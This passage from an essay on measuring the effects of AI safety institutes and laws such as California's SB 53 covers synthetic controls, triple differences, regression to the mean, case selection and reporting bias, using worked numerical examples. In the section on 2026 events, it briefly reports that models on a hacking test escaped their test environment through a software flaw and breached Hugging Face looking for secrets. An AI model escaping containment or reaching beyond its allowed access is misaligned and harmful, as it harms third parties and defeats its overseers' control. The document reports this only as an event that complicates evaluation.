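The data from before the institute opened also cover too short a period. The UK institute opened a year after ChatGPT's release, which leaves 12 monthly data points from when ordinary people used chatbots. Abadie's co-authored study of Germany had 30 years of data before reunification. The better outcome measures may have no earlier record. For example, the institute's own testers produced the figures on how long an expert needs to defeat a model's safeguards, so the same tests have no results from before it existed.

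Evaluators will have four years of data from before New York's office starts work in January 2027. But Illinois and California, the states with the most similar laws, will both be treated by then, so they can't serve as untreated donors. The earlier data also help only if the relationship between the donors and New York has stayed stable.

A synthetic control makes small effects no easier to detect than they are in a national trend. If a country's incident count often differs from its synthetic control by 10 a month, the effect of a regulator that prevents three a month will be undetectable, however many donors there are.

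Treating developers as the units does not solve the problem. The institute has tested more than 30 leading models, so most frontier developers have already had contact with it. If four comparable developers remained untested, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/5. They would also be unusual, since untested developers are likely to be smaller, less cooperative or based in China.

The design that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used on forums suggests it would be better to look for donors inside the treated unit. An outside group could attack one company's models every month with 20 kinds of forbidden request, of which the institute tests only the biological kind. The other 19 kinds would be donors, which is just enough to reach a p-value of 0.05.

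Suppose that before the institute's tests, an expert needs two hours to defeat the biological safeguards, one hour for the fraud safeguards and four for the counterfeiting safeguards. A synthetic control with two-thirds of its weight on fraud and one-third on counterfeiting also takes two hours. A year later, the fraud safeguards take two hours and the counterfeiting safeguards take eight, so the synthetic control takes four. If the biological safeguards now take six hours, the estimated effect of the institute's tests is two hours. Spillovers between safeguards could still bias the estimate, and the outside group would have to start measuring long before the institute began its tests.

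### What newer versions of the method can fix

Most of the recent extensions deal with treated units that the donors can't match well. The earlier example can show how these extensions differ. Its two donors went from 50 to 60 incidents and from 100 to 130, but the country with the regulator now starts at 140, above both donors, and ends at 150.

| Method | Expected count without the regulator | Estimated effect |
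|---|---|---|
| Standard synthetic control (all weight on donor B) | 130 | +20 |
| Donor B's increase added to the country's own starting level | 170 | −20 |
| Augmented synthetic control | 186 | −36 |

The standard method puts all the weight on donor B and ignores the fact that the country had 40 more incidents than B from the start. The second row shows the simplest form of the idea behind synthetic difference-in-differences, which allows a constant gap between the treated unit and its synthetic control and assumes parallel trends. The full method also gives more weight to the most informative earlier periods. It could help with a country such as the United States, which probably has more AI incidents than any mixture of other countries could match, if its count had been moving in parallel with theirs.

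The augmented method adds a prediction model. It fits a model m to the donors that predicts the later outcome from the earlier one, and computes

counterfactual = m(X_1) + Σ w_j·(Y_j − m(X_j))

X_1 is the treated unit's past, and X_j and Y_j are donor j's past and later outcomes. The second part corrects the prediction for the model's error on the donors. With only two donors, the line through them is 1.4 times the earlier count minus 10. It fits both exactly, so the correction is zero and the counterfactual is 1.4 × 140 − 10 = 186. This lets the evaluator handle an extreme unit, but only by extending the line beyond the data. For a country that started with 5 incidents, the same formula predicts −3, which is impossible.

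Wang, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Synthetic Control Method*, developed a version that avoids such impossible results. It also starts with weights and a prediction model, but it uses the model's errors to adjust the weights instead of adding a correction at the end. The weights stay non-negative and sum to one, so the counterfactual always lies between the lowest and highest donor. They found that this version was more accurate than earlier ones on both simulated and real data, but for the country that started at 140, it could never give a counterfactual above 130.

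These refinements help when the donors are valid but match imperfectly. They help much less when evaluating a safety institute, where the main problem is a lack of untreated donors. Wang and colleagues, like Abadie, assume that donors never receive the treatment and that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Better weights can't make up for donors that violate those assumptions.

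## How can the body's effect be separated from other events at the same time?

Neither difference-in-differences nor a synthetic control can remove the effect of a confounding shock, an event that affects only the treated unit at about the time a new body or law starts. For example, it is hard to tell whether SB 53, California's law for frontier developers, changed how developers manage risk, because it took effect on 1 January 2026 and the rest of the year was unusually eventful.

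*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after measurement. It traces how developers' safety frameworks changed from one version to the next. Among revisions before 2026, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, compared with 72% among later revisions. The share of changes that a reader could not identify from the developer's own account rose from 60% to 67%. Developers therefore seem to have weakened their commitments slightly less often but been slightly less open about the changes. Zhu makes no causal claim because there were only a few revisions in each period.

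### What else happened in 2026

The biggest shock, the growth in AI capabilities, had no single date. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of hacking tasks leading models could finish alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is about sixfold growth in a year, compared with about threefold under its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend, partly because its longest tasks had become too easy for them.

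On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no human defenders, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The institute saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), but it gave no new doubling time.

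More capable models can do more damage, so growth in capability increases incidents. It probably also strengthens safeguards, because developers have more to fear from misuse. But it may increase competition too, and tempt developers to weaken their promises.

On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, and ruled out compulsory licensing (White House, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The scheme would tend to increase testing, which an evaluator could mistake for an effect of SB 53. In September advocacy groups were still asking the administration to publish the scheme (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), so an outside evaluator would have struggled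 to find out what companies were expected to do.

The model-sharing site Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Metz, *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*). The models were taking a hacking test with lowered safeguards, escaped the test environment through a flaw in another company's software, and searched for secret information they could use in the test. The breach adds to the incident count and gives every developer a reason to tighten its controls.

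California added to its own rules in September. The governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September and an executive order on 18 September that brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee both (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

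| Date in 2026 | Event | Likely push on safeguards | Likely push on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All year | Fast growth in capability | Up, unless competition dominates | Up |
| 2 June | US order on voluntary review | Up | Down |
| 16 and 21 July | Hugging Face breach disclosed | Up | Up at first, then perhaps down |
| 2 August | EU AI Office can investigate and fine | Up | Down |
| 9 and 18 September | California's auditor laws and order | Up | Down |
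| 29 September | White House accord | Up | Down |

A simple comparison of 2025 with 2026 could lead to opposite verdicts on SB 53, depending on the outcome measured. Almost every event in the table pushes safeguards up, so the comparison will probably overstate the law's effect on safeguards. If the outcome is incidents, growth in capability may outweigh everything else and make the law look useless or harmful.

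Some events could also push companies in the opposite direction. A company that expected Congress to impose strict rules might relax after an order that ruled out licensing, or after an accord whose message Basu (2026) summed up as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The events are also linked. Crowell & Moring's lawyers think the June order was a reaction to the hacking risks of frontier models, and that recent breaches helped prompt the wave of state laws. SB 53 may have caused some of the later events, since the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) credits it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. If a developer improved its controls in 2026 to prepare for New York's law, and New York would not have acted without California's example, then subtracting that improvement removes part of SB 53's effect. Evaluators should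 therefore try to subtract only the effects of events that SB 53 did not cause.

### Short windows and other start dates

Comparing December 2025 with January 2026 would leave out every dated event in the table. Capability would have grown by only about 16% between the two months if it doubled every 4.7 months.

A window this short works badly for anything that companies do slowly. Zhu's collection holds only 19 labelled revisions of safety frameworks since 2023, so two months would contain about one. A short window also fails if companies acted early. The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the first version of an Anthropic compliance document that closely follows the law's wording dates from December 2025. A December-to-January comparison would count that document as part of the baseline without the law. An evaluator could begin the window before the signing, but a longer window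 would include more unrelated events.

Testing other start dates is an easy check, like the re-dating in the deepfake study. Suppose outside testers measure every month what share of dangerous requests a group of models refuses. The share rises by 2 points around 1 January 2026, by 2 points around 1 October 2025, when nothing relevant happened, and by 12 points around 21 July 2026. The January rise is no larger than ordinary noise, and the breach is a much more likely cause of the July rise.

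Safeguards can improve substantially without any change in the law. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 was already in force when both models came out, and OpenAI credits the gain to new training techniques.

The check misses laws that work gradually, because they produce no jump on any date, and an evaluator who tries 20 dates will probably find a jump somewhere by luck. Events can also be too close together to separate. The June order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary scheme, and the EU's powers began on 2 August. Both dates fall within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, so monthly data cannot separate the effects of the three events.

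### Outcomes the law could not affect

A negative control is an outcome that the body or law could not plausibly change but that the other suspected events would. If that outcome changes, something other than the body or law caused it. SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, so a possible negative control is how well models refuse to help with ordinary scams.

Suppose refusals of requests about biological weapons rise from 60% to 80% in 2026, while refusals of scam requests rise from 60% to 72%. The 12-point rise in scam refusals is evidence that companies were improving their safeguards for reasons other than the law. Subtracting it from the 20-point rise in refusals about biological weapons gives an estimated effect of 8 points, assuming both rates would have risen by the same number of points without the law.

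Spillovers can distort this comparison too, for instance if a compliance team hired because of SB 53 improves all of a company's safeguards. A negative control can also miss a shock, which is harder to notice. After the July breach, a company might rush to strengthen its safeguards against hacking but leave its safeguards against scams alone. An evaluator using the scam safeguards as the negative control would see no change and wrongly conclude that no shock had occurred. A better control for that shock would be something that a hacking scare would affect but SB 53 would not, such as how quickly the company patches its ordinary software.

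### Triple differences

The study of European venture investment used a triple difference to compare industries as well as places. For SB 53, an evaluator could compare kinds of risk as well as firms. For example, an outside group could score firms on the percentage of good safety practices they follow, before and after SB 53.

| | Catastrophic risks | Other risks | Difference between the changes |
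|---|---|---|---|
| Firms the law covers | 50 → 75 (+25) | 40 → 50 (+10) | +15 |
| Firms it does not cover | 30 → 40 (+10) | 30 → 33 (+3) | +7 |
| Triple difference | | | +8 |

The covered firms improved by 15 points more on catastrophic risks than on other risks. But firms outside the law also improved by 7 points more on catastrophic risks, perhaps because models capable of hacking alarmed everyone. The remaining 8 points are the estimated effect of the law. This method assumes that, without the law, the gap between the two kinds of risk would have changed equally in both groups, but it doesn't require the groups to have parallel trends.

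To see which shocks cancel out, write the change in a covered firm's score on catastrophic risks as

change = g + f + r + s + effect

Here g is anything that moved every score, f is anything that moved all the scores of covered firms, r is anything that moved catastrophic-risk scores at every firm, and s is a shock that moved only the catastrophic-risk scores of covered firms. The comparisons remove g, f and r but leave s plus the law's effect. If that sum is 8 points and s is 5, the law's effect is 3 points.

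Several of the events of 2026 belong in s. The White House accord covers hacking, biological and chemical dangers at six leading companies, which are very likely among the firms SB 53 covers most strictly. The June order also applied only to the most capable models. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the closest existing legislation to SB 53, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, and the safety frameworks Zhu studied fall under both. Illinois's law copied California's thresholds. Most of its duties begin only in 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, but companies may prepare years ahead.

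### How strongly the law covers a firm

If a law works, firms with more duties should change more. SB 53 has two levels of duties, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations are frontier developers, which must publish transparency reports and protect whistleblowers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are large frontier developers, which must also publish and follow a safety framework.

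Suppose scores rise by 3 points at firms outside the law, 6 points at frontier developers and 14 points at large frontier developers. An effective law would produce this dose-response pattern, but other events at the same time could also have produced it. Larger developers had more capable models, more reason to fear a breach and more attention from Washington, so those events probably affected them more.

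The differences between the law's duties allow a sharper test. If the law works, whistleblower protection should improve at both levels, but safety frameworks only at the higher one. A general scare about AI would not obviously produce the same pattern, although the difference between levels could shrink if smaller companies copied a larger rival's framework.

Legal coverage can also be a poor measure of the dose. According to the text of SB 53, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, the major developers had "already voluntarily" adopted and published frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* dates the practice to 2023 and notes that several developers expanded their frameworks in 2025. A company that already did everything the law requires received almost no dose, however many legal duties it has. A better measure is the gap between what the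 law requires and what the company did before it, but companies with wide gaps might have caught up without the law.

### Adjusting for growth in use

AI use grew fast in 2026, and more use creates more chances for something to go wrong. Evaluators call this exposure, and they usually adjust for it by dividing incidents by some measure of it. If incidents rise from 40 to 60 while users double from 100 million to 200 million, the rate falls 25%, from 0.40 to 0.30 incidents per million users.

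Dividing incidents by the number of users is misleading if the law itself changes how many people use AI. There were 60 incidents among 200 million users in the year with the law, and the right conclusion depends on what would have happened without it.

| Year without the law | Users | Incidents | Rate per million | Law's effect on incidents | Law's effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same use, riskier models | 200 million | 80 | 0.40 | −20 | −25% |
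| More use, equally risky models | 250 million | 75 | 0.30 | −15 | 0% |
| More use, but only by people who cause no incidents | 250 million | 60 | 0.24 | 0 | +25% |

In the second row, the law prevented 15 incidents by deterring 50 million users, but the rate does not show this. In the third row, the law prevented no incidents and deterred 50 million harmless users. As a result, the rate is 25% higher than it would have been without the law, which looks like a loss of safety, but the actual harm is lost use.

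If a law changes how much people use AI, dividing incidents by use can bias the estimate of the law's effect. An evaluator can avoid this by dividing by something the law can't affect, such as a forecast of use made before the law passed, or by reporting incidents and use as separate outcomes. The bias is probably small for SB 53, which mostly requires documents and reports. It would matter more for the EU AI Office, which can restrict access to a model.

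The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure when models can do far more than before. An evaluator might instead count the hours that AI agents work, but an hour of work by GPT-6.2 Astra exposes the public to more risk than an hour by a 2024 model.

### How large would a hidden shock have to be?

No list of events is complete, so evaluators also calculate how large an unknown shock would have to be to erase the result. If the triple-difference estimate of 8 points has a margin of error of 5 points, a hidden shock that raised only the covered firms' catastrophic-risk scores by 8 points would explain the whole estimate. A shock of 3 points would be enough to bring the low end of the estimate's range to zero. Evaluators then compare these figures with shocks of known size. If the accord alone could plausibly add 5 points, the finding is fragile.

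Zhu's before-and-after figures are also weak evidence, because one company's decision about one document can change them by more than the effect an evaluator is looking for. Leaving Meta out of the counts shrinks the 6-point fall in the share of weakening changes to 1 point, while leaving Anthropic out increases it to 15 points. The two developers with comparable revisions before and after the date also moved in opposite directions on disclosure. The share of changes that readers couldn't identify rose from 56% to 67% at Anthropic and fell from 75% to 48% at Google DeepMind.

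The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth published a more systematic method in 2023. It replaces the parallel trends assumption with a limit on how far apart the treated and comparison units could have drifted. One version takes the limit from the past:

|δ_t − δ_(t−1)| ≤ M̄ × (largest change in δ between neighbouring periods before the law)

δ_t is the gap that would have opened between the two groups by period t without the law. With M̄ = 1, the hidden drift in each period after the law can be as large as the worst one before it, and with M̄ = 2 it can be twice as large.

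For example, suppose the gap between covered and uncovered firms was −2 points in the second quarter of 2025, +1 in the third and 0 in the fourth, the baseline. The largest change between quarters was 3 points, from the second to the third. If M̄ = 1, the hidden drift could reach 3 points in the first quarter after the law, 6 in the second, and so on.

| Quarter of 2026 | Estimated effect | Range if M̄ = 1 | M̄ at which the effect could be zero |
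|---|---|---|---|
| First | +6 | +3 to +9 | 2.0 |
| Second | +8 | +2 to +14 | 1.3 |
| Third | +11 | +2 to +20 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | +12 | 0 to +24 | 1.0 |

The estimate doubles over the year, but the evidence for it gets weaker because the hidden drift has had longer to build up. These ranges would be wider if they included sampling error, as the full method does.

Another version limits how much the slope of the drift can change. If the gap had been growing by a steady 1 point a quarter before the law, the simplest assumption is that it would have grown by another point in the next quarter, which lowers the estimated effect from 6 points to 5. If the slope can change by up to 2 points, the drift in that quarter could be anywhere from −1 to +3, and the effect anywhere from 3 to 7. This version suits slow causes such as growth in AI capability. The first version suits sudden events better, provided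 that past events were about as large as the ones after the law.

An evaluator of SB 53 who sets M̄ at 1 assumes that no other event in 2026 moved developers more than the largest shock of 2025 did. That is doubtful. OpenAI called the July breach "unprecedented", and it came in the same few months as a federal order, new EU powers and an accord among leading companies.

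## How does the choice of cases distort the result?

Even if evaluators could list every shock of 2026, they would still need to ask how each case entered the study. Governments choose when to create a body, developers choose whether to work with it, and researchers choose which examples and calculations to report. If any of these choices depends on the outcome, the estimate can be badly wrong even when every figure in it is accurate.

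### Bodies created after a bad year

Suppose a country averages four serious AI incidents a year and the underlying risk never changes. If the incidents are independent of each other, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution and reaches eight or more in about 5% of years. The average count in those bad years is

E[X | X ≥ 8] = 4 × P(X ≥ 7) ÷ P(X ≥ 8) = 4 × 0.1107 ÷ 0.0511 ≈ 8.7

If the government reacts to such a year by opening a regulator, the next year will have four incidents on average, a 54% fall that the regulator did not cause. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary period to follow an unusually bad one.

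Comparison countries don't remove the bias that arises when a country creates a regulator after an unusually bad year. Suppose 20 countries each average four incidents a year. In a given year, about one of them will have eight or more by chance, while the others average about 3.7. The next year, the expected number is four again in every country. If the unlucky country created a regulator after its bad year, a difference-in-differences estimate would show a reduction of about five incidents, even if the regulator had no effect.

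Fast growth in incidents can hide the fall toward the average, but the estimate of the regulator's effect will still be wrong. If the underlying average doubles from four to eight, the unlucky country's count falls from 8.7 to about eight, which looks like a modest improvement. But an evaluator who knows that incidents doubled elsewhere will expect 17 and conclude that the regulator prevented nine.

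British speed cameras are a well-studied example. Officials could generally put a camera at a site only if it had had a certain number of serious crashes in recent years, so some cameras went to places that had just been unlucky. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reviews a national evaluation in which Linda Mountain and Mike Maher corrected for this at 216 urban sites.

| Urban sites | Fall in fatal or serious crashes, allowing for the national trend | Fall after also allowing for regression to the mean |
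|---|---|---|
| 52 fixed cameras | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| 164 mobile cameras | 51.6% | 17.6% |

The correction made less difference to injury crashes of all severities, where the estimate for fixed cameras went from 18.8% to 16.6%. These crashes are more common, so chance affects their numbers less. Serious AI incidents are rarer than serious crashes, so a correction for them would probably have to be large.

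Evaluators have no standard correction to apply. At 56 mobile camera sites in Northumbria, a 32% fall in casualties shrank to 7% after researchers allowed for the trend and regression to the mean, according to York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025). At 22 sites in North Yorkshire, a 28% fall shrank only to 20%.

Most of these corrections use a method called empirical Bayes. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, estimated what each site should have expected without a camera as a weighted average:

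expected count = w × μ + (1 − w) × X, where w = 1 ÷ (1 + μ/K)

X is the count in the bad period, μ is the average for similar places, and K is larger the more alike those places are. Suppose similar countries average four AI incidents and K is 2, close to the 1.9 that Mountain and colleagues used for one kind of road. Then w, the weight given to the average, is one-third, and a country that had 10 incidents should expect eight the next year even without a regulator. If it opens a regulator and has six, the raw fall from 10 is 40%, but the corrected fall from eight is 25%.

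Correcting for regression to the mean requires an average from similar places, and it is hard to decide which places are similar. Mountain and Maher took their average from ordinary main roads in six counties. But engineers and police had picked the camera sites partly for their history of speed-related crashes, so those sites were probably more dangerous than ordinary roads even in a normal year. Allsop therefore thought the correction was too large. He judged that fixed urban cameras had cut deaths and serious injuries by 35–40%, compared with 47% before any correction.

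Allsop also had evidence that some correction was necessary. In four areas, the sites that later got cameras had 757 serious crashes or casualties in one three-year period and 910 in the next, which served as the baseline. Because the national total was falling, he would have expected about 681 in the baseline period. About a quarter of the baseline was therefore excess that would probably have disappeared without the cameras.

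Allsop's objection is stronger for AI. When a government creates a regulator after a bad year, that year may have been bad by chance or because models had become more dangerous, and there are few similar countries from which to estimate a normal year. A simpler remedy is to leave the bad year out of the baseline or to use a much longer baseline. If the two years before the bad one had four incidents each, a three-year baseline would average 5.6 incidents a year, and the false fall would shrink from 54% to 28%.

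Another remedy is to study everyone the body could affect. An evaluation in West London counted crashes across the whole road network, where bad luck at some sites balances good luck at others, and compared them with crashes in the rest of London. It estimated that speed cameras reduced fatal or serious crashes on the main roads by 6.4%. For the EU AI Office, this would mean studying all providers of general-purpose models, rather than only the 30 or so companies it wrote to because they were behind. An office could also choose at random whom to inspect.

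### Models that developers choose to share

The UK institute tests models under voluntary agreements, so it tests a model only if the developer agrees. The institute also selects among models. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, explained that it couldn't test every released model and chose which to test by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the models would be.

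These choices bias a comparison of tested and untested models in opposite directions, depending on the outcome. Companies that invite government testers probably care more about safeguards than those that refuse. But the institute looks for the most capable models, which can do the most damage. In this hypothetical example, testing helps on both outcomes:

| Outcome | Tested models | The same models, had nobody tested them | Untested models | Raw difference | True effect |
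|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours needed to defeat safeguards | 6 | 5 | 1 | +5 | +1 |
| Serious incidents a year per model | 30 | 35 | 10 | +20 | −5 |

The raw difference is the true effect plus the gap that would have existed without the institute. For safeguards, that gap is four hours, so the institute looks five times as effective as it is. For incidents, the gap is 25, so a useful institute looks harmful.

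Comparing changes instead of levels removes a gap that stays constant, but willing companies may also improve faster. If their safeguards would have gone from five hours to eight without any tests, while those of other companies went from one to two, the difference-in-differences estimate of the institute's effect would be two hours even if its tests did nothing.

Outsiders can't measure the gap because they don't know which models belong in which group. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's reply that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on models being tested, for commercial and security reasons. He gave the same answer in March to a question about xAI's Grok. The Indian Express reported that in October he named one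 model under test, Gemini 4 Argon, but didn't give the full list.

The group of untested models is probably small and unusual. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports Narayan as saying in August 2026 that Britain had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. That access helps the institute's work, but it leaves hardly any similar models to compare with the tested ones.

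Developers could also withhold particular models from testers. If an expert would need 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 hours to defeat the safeguards of five models, the average is four hours. If developers withhold the two weakest models, the average for the tested models rises to 5.7 hours, even though no safeguard has changed. There is no public evidence that developers do this, but they could, because they decide on access one release at a time.

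The best comparison would use models that went untested for reasons unrelated to their safety. The White House's reported request to hold new models back from British testers may have produced some, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. According to Kelly, an American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, so a model's safeguards should not have affected the decision to withhold it. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

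An evaluator could compare the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol at launch, which at least holds the developer constant. This would still be weak evidence, because the two models differ in other ways, OpenAI may have applied what it learned from the tests to both, and American officials may have found the same flaws. Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 would be less useful, since the company may have had its own reasons. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

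### Famous successes as evidence

People who want a strong AI regulator often point to aviation and medicines, which became much safer under strict oversight. But everyone already knows how those cases turned out. The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained why this is a problem in a paper on how researchers choose countries to study.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) examined the claim that suppressing trade unions helps poor countries grow. Scholars had based the claim on fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which controlled their workers tightly. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Among a group of East Asian countries, repression explained 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world, slow-growing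 countries had repressed their workers just as often as fast-growing ones, and repression explained 7% of the variation, with a slightly negative relationship.

Studying only East Asian economies selects for high growth even if nobody picked the countries for that reason, because those economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Similarly, someone who studies only regulators that are still famous has probably selected for success without meaning to.

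Studying only successful cases could mislead AI policy. Suppose 40 industries each got a new regulator. In 30 of them the regulator had to approve products before sale, and in 10 it did not. Six of the 30 industries became very safe, and so did two of the 10, so the success rate was 20% either way and approval made no difference. A researcher who studies only the eight successes will find that 75% of them had regulators with approval powers, and may well recommend those powers for AI. But 75% of the other 32 industries had such regulators too.

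Geddes's remedy is to choose cases by the supposed cause and then see what happened. She tried this on Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats lead to revolutions in countries with a certain social structure, which Skocpol had based mainly on France, Russia and China. Geddes took Latin American countries with roughly the right structure and looked for those that had lost a war and been invaded or lost territory. Only one of the eight such defeats was followed by a revolution within 20 years, and two other revolutions happened without a defeat. This cast doubt on a theory that fitted the original cases well, though she didn't consider it a final refutation because her measure of threat was crude.

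An AI policy researcher could do the same by listing every regulator with the power to approve products that a country created in certain decades, including the forgotten ones, before looking at safety records. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) ran simulations and found that rules for choosing cases varied strongly in how reliably they led to valid conclusions about causes.

Geddes still defended studies of famous cases as "ideal for digging into the details of how phenomena come about". Such studies suggest possible causes and turn up facts that existing theories can't explain, although they can't test the theories they inspire. A study of aviation could trace how investigators turned the lessons of one crash into a change that every airline had to make. This would suggest a mechanism to look for in AI, but wouldn't show how often it works. Famous cases can also disprove a claim that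 something is necessary. American cars are a counterexample to the claim that no industry becomes safe without approval before sale, because their manufacturers certify their own compliance and cars still became much safer.

Recent AI policy papers differ in whether their analogies include failures. Narayan's story about factory inspectors in 1833 is a single success. The Council on Foreign Relations discusses a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to model an AI standards body on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. It also discusses a failure, the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The Council notes a limit to the FINRA analogy as well, which is that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset.

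This is a sensible use of cases because it identifies a danger (dependence on industry money) and a difference that designers need to plan for. But one model and one warning can't show how often industry-funded overseers fail. Measuring that would require also counting the overseers nobody writes about.

### Choices made after seeing the results

Evaluators also select cases when they decide which calculations to report. Geddes gives an example in which a study's end date mattered. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that inflation tends to come under control as rival groups learn that fighting over shares of national income is futile. His case study of Chile ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 84% in 1955 to 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of such learning. The two years of low inflation probably reflected the policies of one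 conservative government.

An evaluator of an AI body might choose among four donor pools, three start dates and five outcomes, which gives 60 possible analyses. If the body had no effect, about three of them would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Reporting one of those three without mentioning the other 59 analyses would present chance as a finding. An honest evaluator can do this too, because it is natural to keep adjusting an analysis while the answer looks strange and to stop when it looks sensible.

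The main remedy is a pre-specified analysis, in which the evaluator publishes the choice of outcome measure, comparison units, dates, scale and statistical model before seeing any results. An evaluator could still publish a plan for New York's office before it opens. The plan might compare developers above and below the revenue threshold, treat 2026 as the last year before the office opens, and measure percentage changes.

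A plan can't anticipate everything. Someone who wrote one for SB 53 in 2025 would not have known about the Hugging Face breach. Evaluators can depart from a plan, as long as they explain why and also report the result of the planned analysis. Plans are also less useful for older bodies such as the UK institute, because an evaluator who already knows the data can tailor the plan to fit it.

Another remedy is to report every reasonable analysis. In 2020, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson published a method for this called the specification curve, which sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and shows which choices produced each one. In the earlier example, a country's incidents rose from 100 to 130 after a regulator opened, while a neighbour's rose from 50 to 75. A second neighbour, where incidents rose from 200 to 220, could be added as another comparison.

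| Comparison | Scale of change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| First neighbour | Percentage | −20 |
| First neighbour | Absolute | +5 |
| Average of both | Absolute | +7.5 |
| Second neighbour | Absolute | +10 |
| Average of both | Percentage | +12 |
| Second neighbour | Percentage | +20 |

The regulator's supporters could publish only the first row, and its critics could publish only the last. A reader who sees all six rows can tell that the favourable result depends on one neighbour and one scale.

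Five of the six rows suggest that the regulator made things worse, but the rows don't deserve equal weight, because absolute changes are usually a poorer choice than percentage changes for AI incidents. The three percentage estimates run from −20 to +20, so these data can't settle the question. A specification curve also doesn't protect against a flaw that every analysis shares, such as a shock that hit only the country with the regulator.

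### Results that stay private

The new bodies decide what outsiders can study. The AI Safety Institute wrote in 2024 that it aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results. The AI Security Institute has since said it can't release everything because the results often contain sensitive material. Withholding some results is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals, but it makes the published results a poor sample of the whole.

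Suppose testers attack ten companies' new models and find that, compared with the previous versions, the time needed to defeat the safeguards has doubled at four companies, halved at four and stayed the same at two. Safeguards will seem twice as strong as before if the institute publishes only the four improvements, and half as strong if it publishes only the four declines.

The direction of the real bias is hard to guess. An institute might prefer to publish improvements that make its work look effective, or alarming results that justify a larger budget. Secrecy rules probably keep the most dangerous findings unpublished. The AI Security Institute's Trends Report included unflattering comparisons along with the 40-fold one, but it named no models or companies, so readers can't tell how typical the chosen pairs were.

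An institute could reduce this problem without revealing anything sensitive. Each year it could publish the number of safeguard tests it ran, the share whose results it released, and the median time its experts needed across all the tests. A parliamentary committee with confidential access could check the figures. This would stop a few well-chosen results from being taken as representative, though a body could still change what it counts as an incident or a flaw.

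## What happens when the new body changes what gets reported?

A new body often changes how people count harm as well as how much harm there is. A simple identity separates the two:

reports = harms × share detected × share reported

Harms are all harmful events, including those nobody noticed. The share detected is the fraction noticed by someone who could report them. The share reported is the fraction of detected harms that reach the record the evaluator uses.

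Suppose a country has 100 harmful incidents in the year before a regulator opens. Companies detect 40% of them and report half of those, which gives 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 reports. In the regulator's first year, incidents fall to 80, but companies now detect 62.5% and report 80% of those, which gives 80 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 40 reports. Reports double even though incidents fall by a fifth, because the share of incidents reported rises from 20% to 50%.

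An evaluator who sees only the rise from 20 to 40 can't tell what happened to harm without knowing how much coverage changed.

| Share of incidents reaching the regulator in its first year | Harms implied by 40 reports | Change from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 200 | +100% |
| 30% | 133 | +33% |
| 40% | 100 | 0 |
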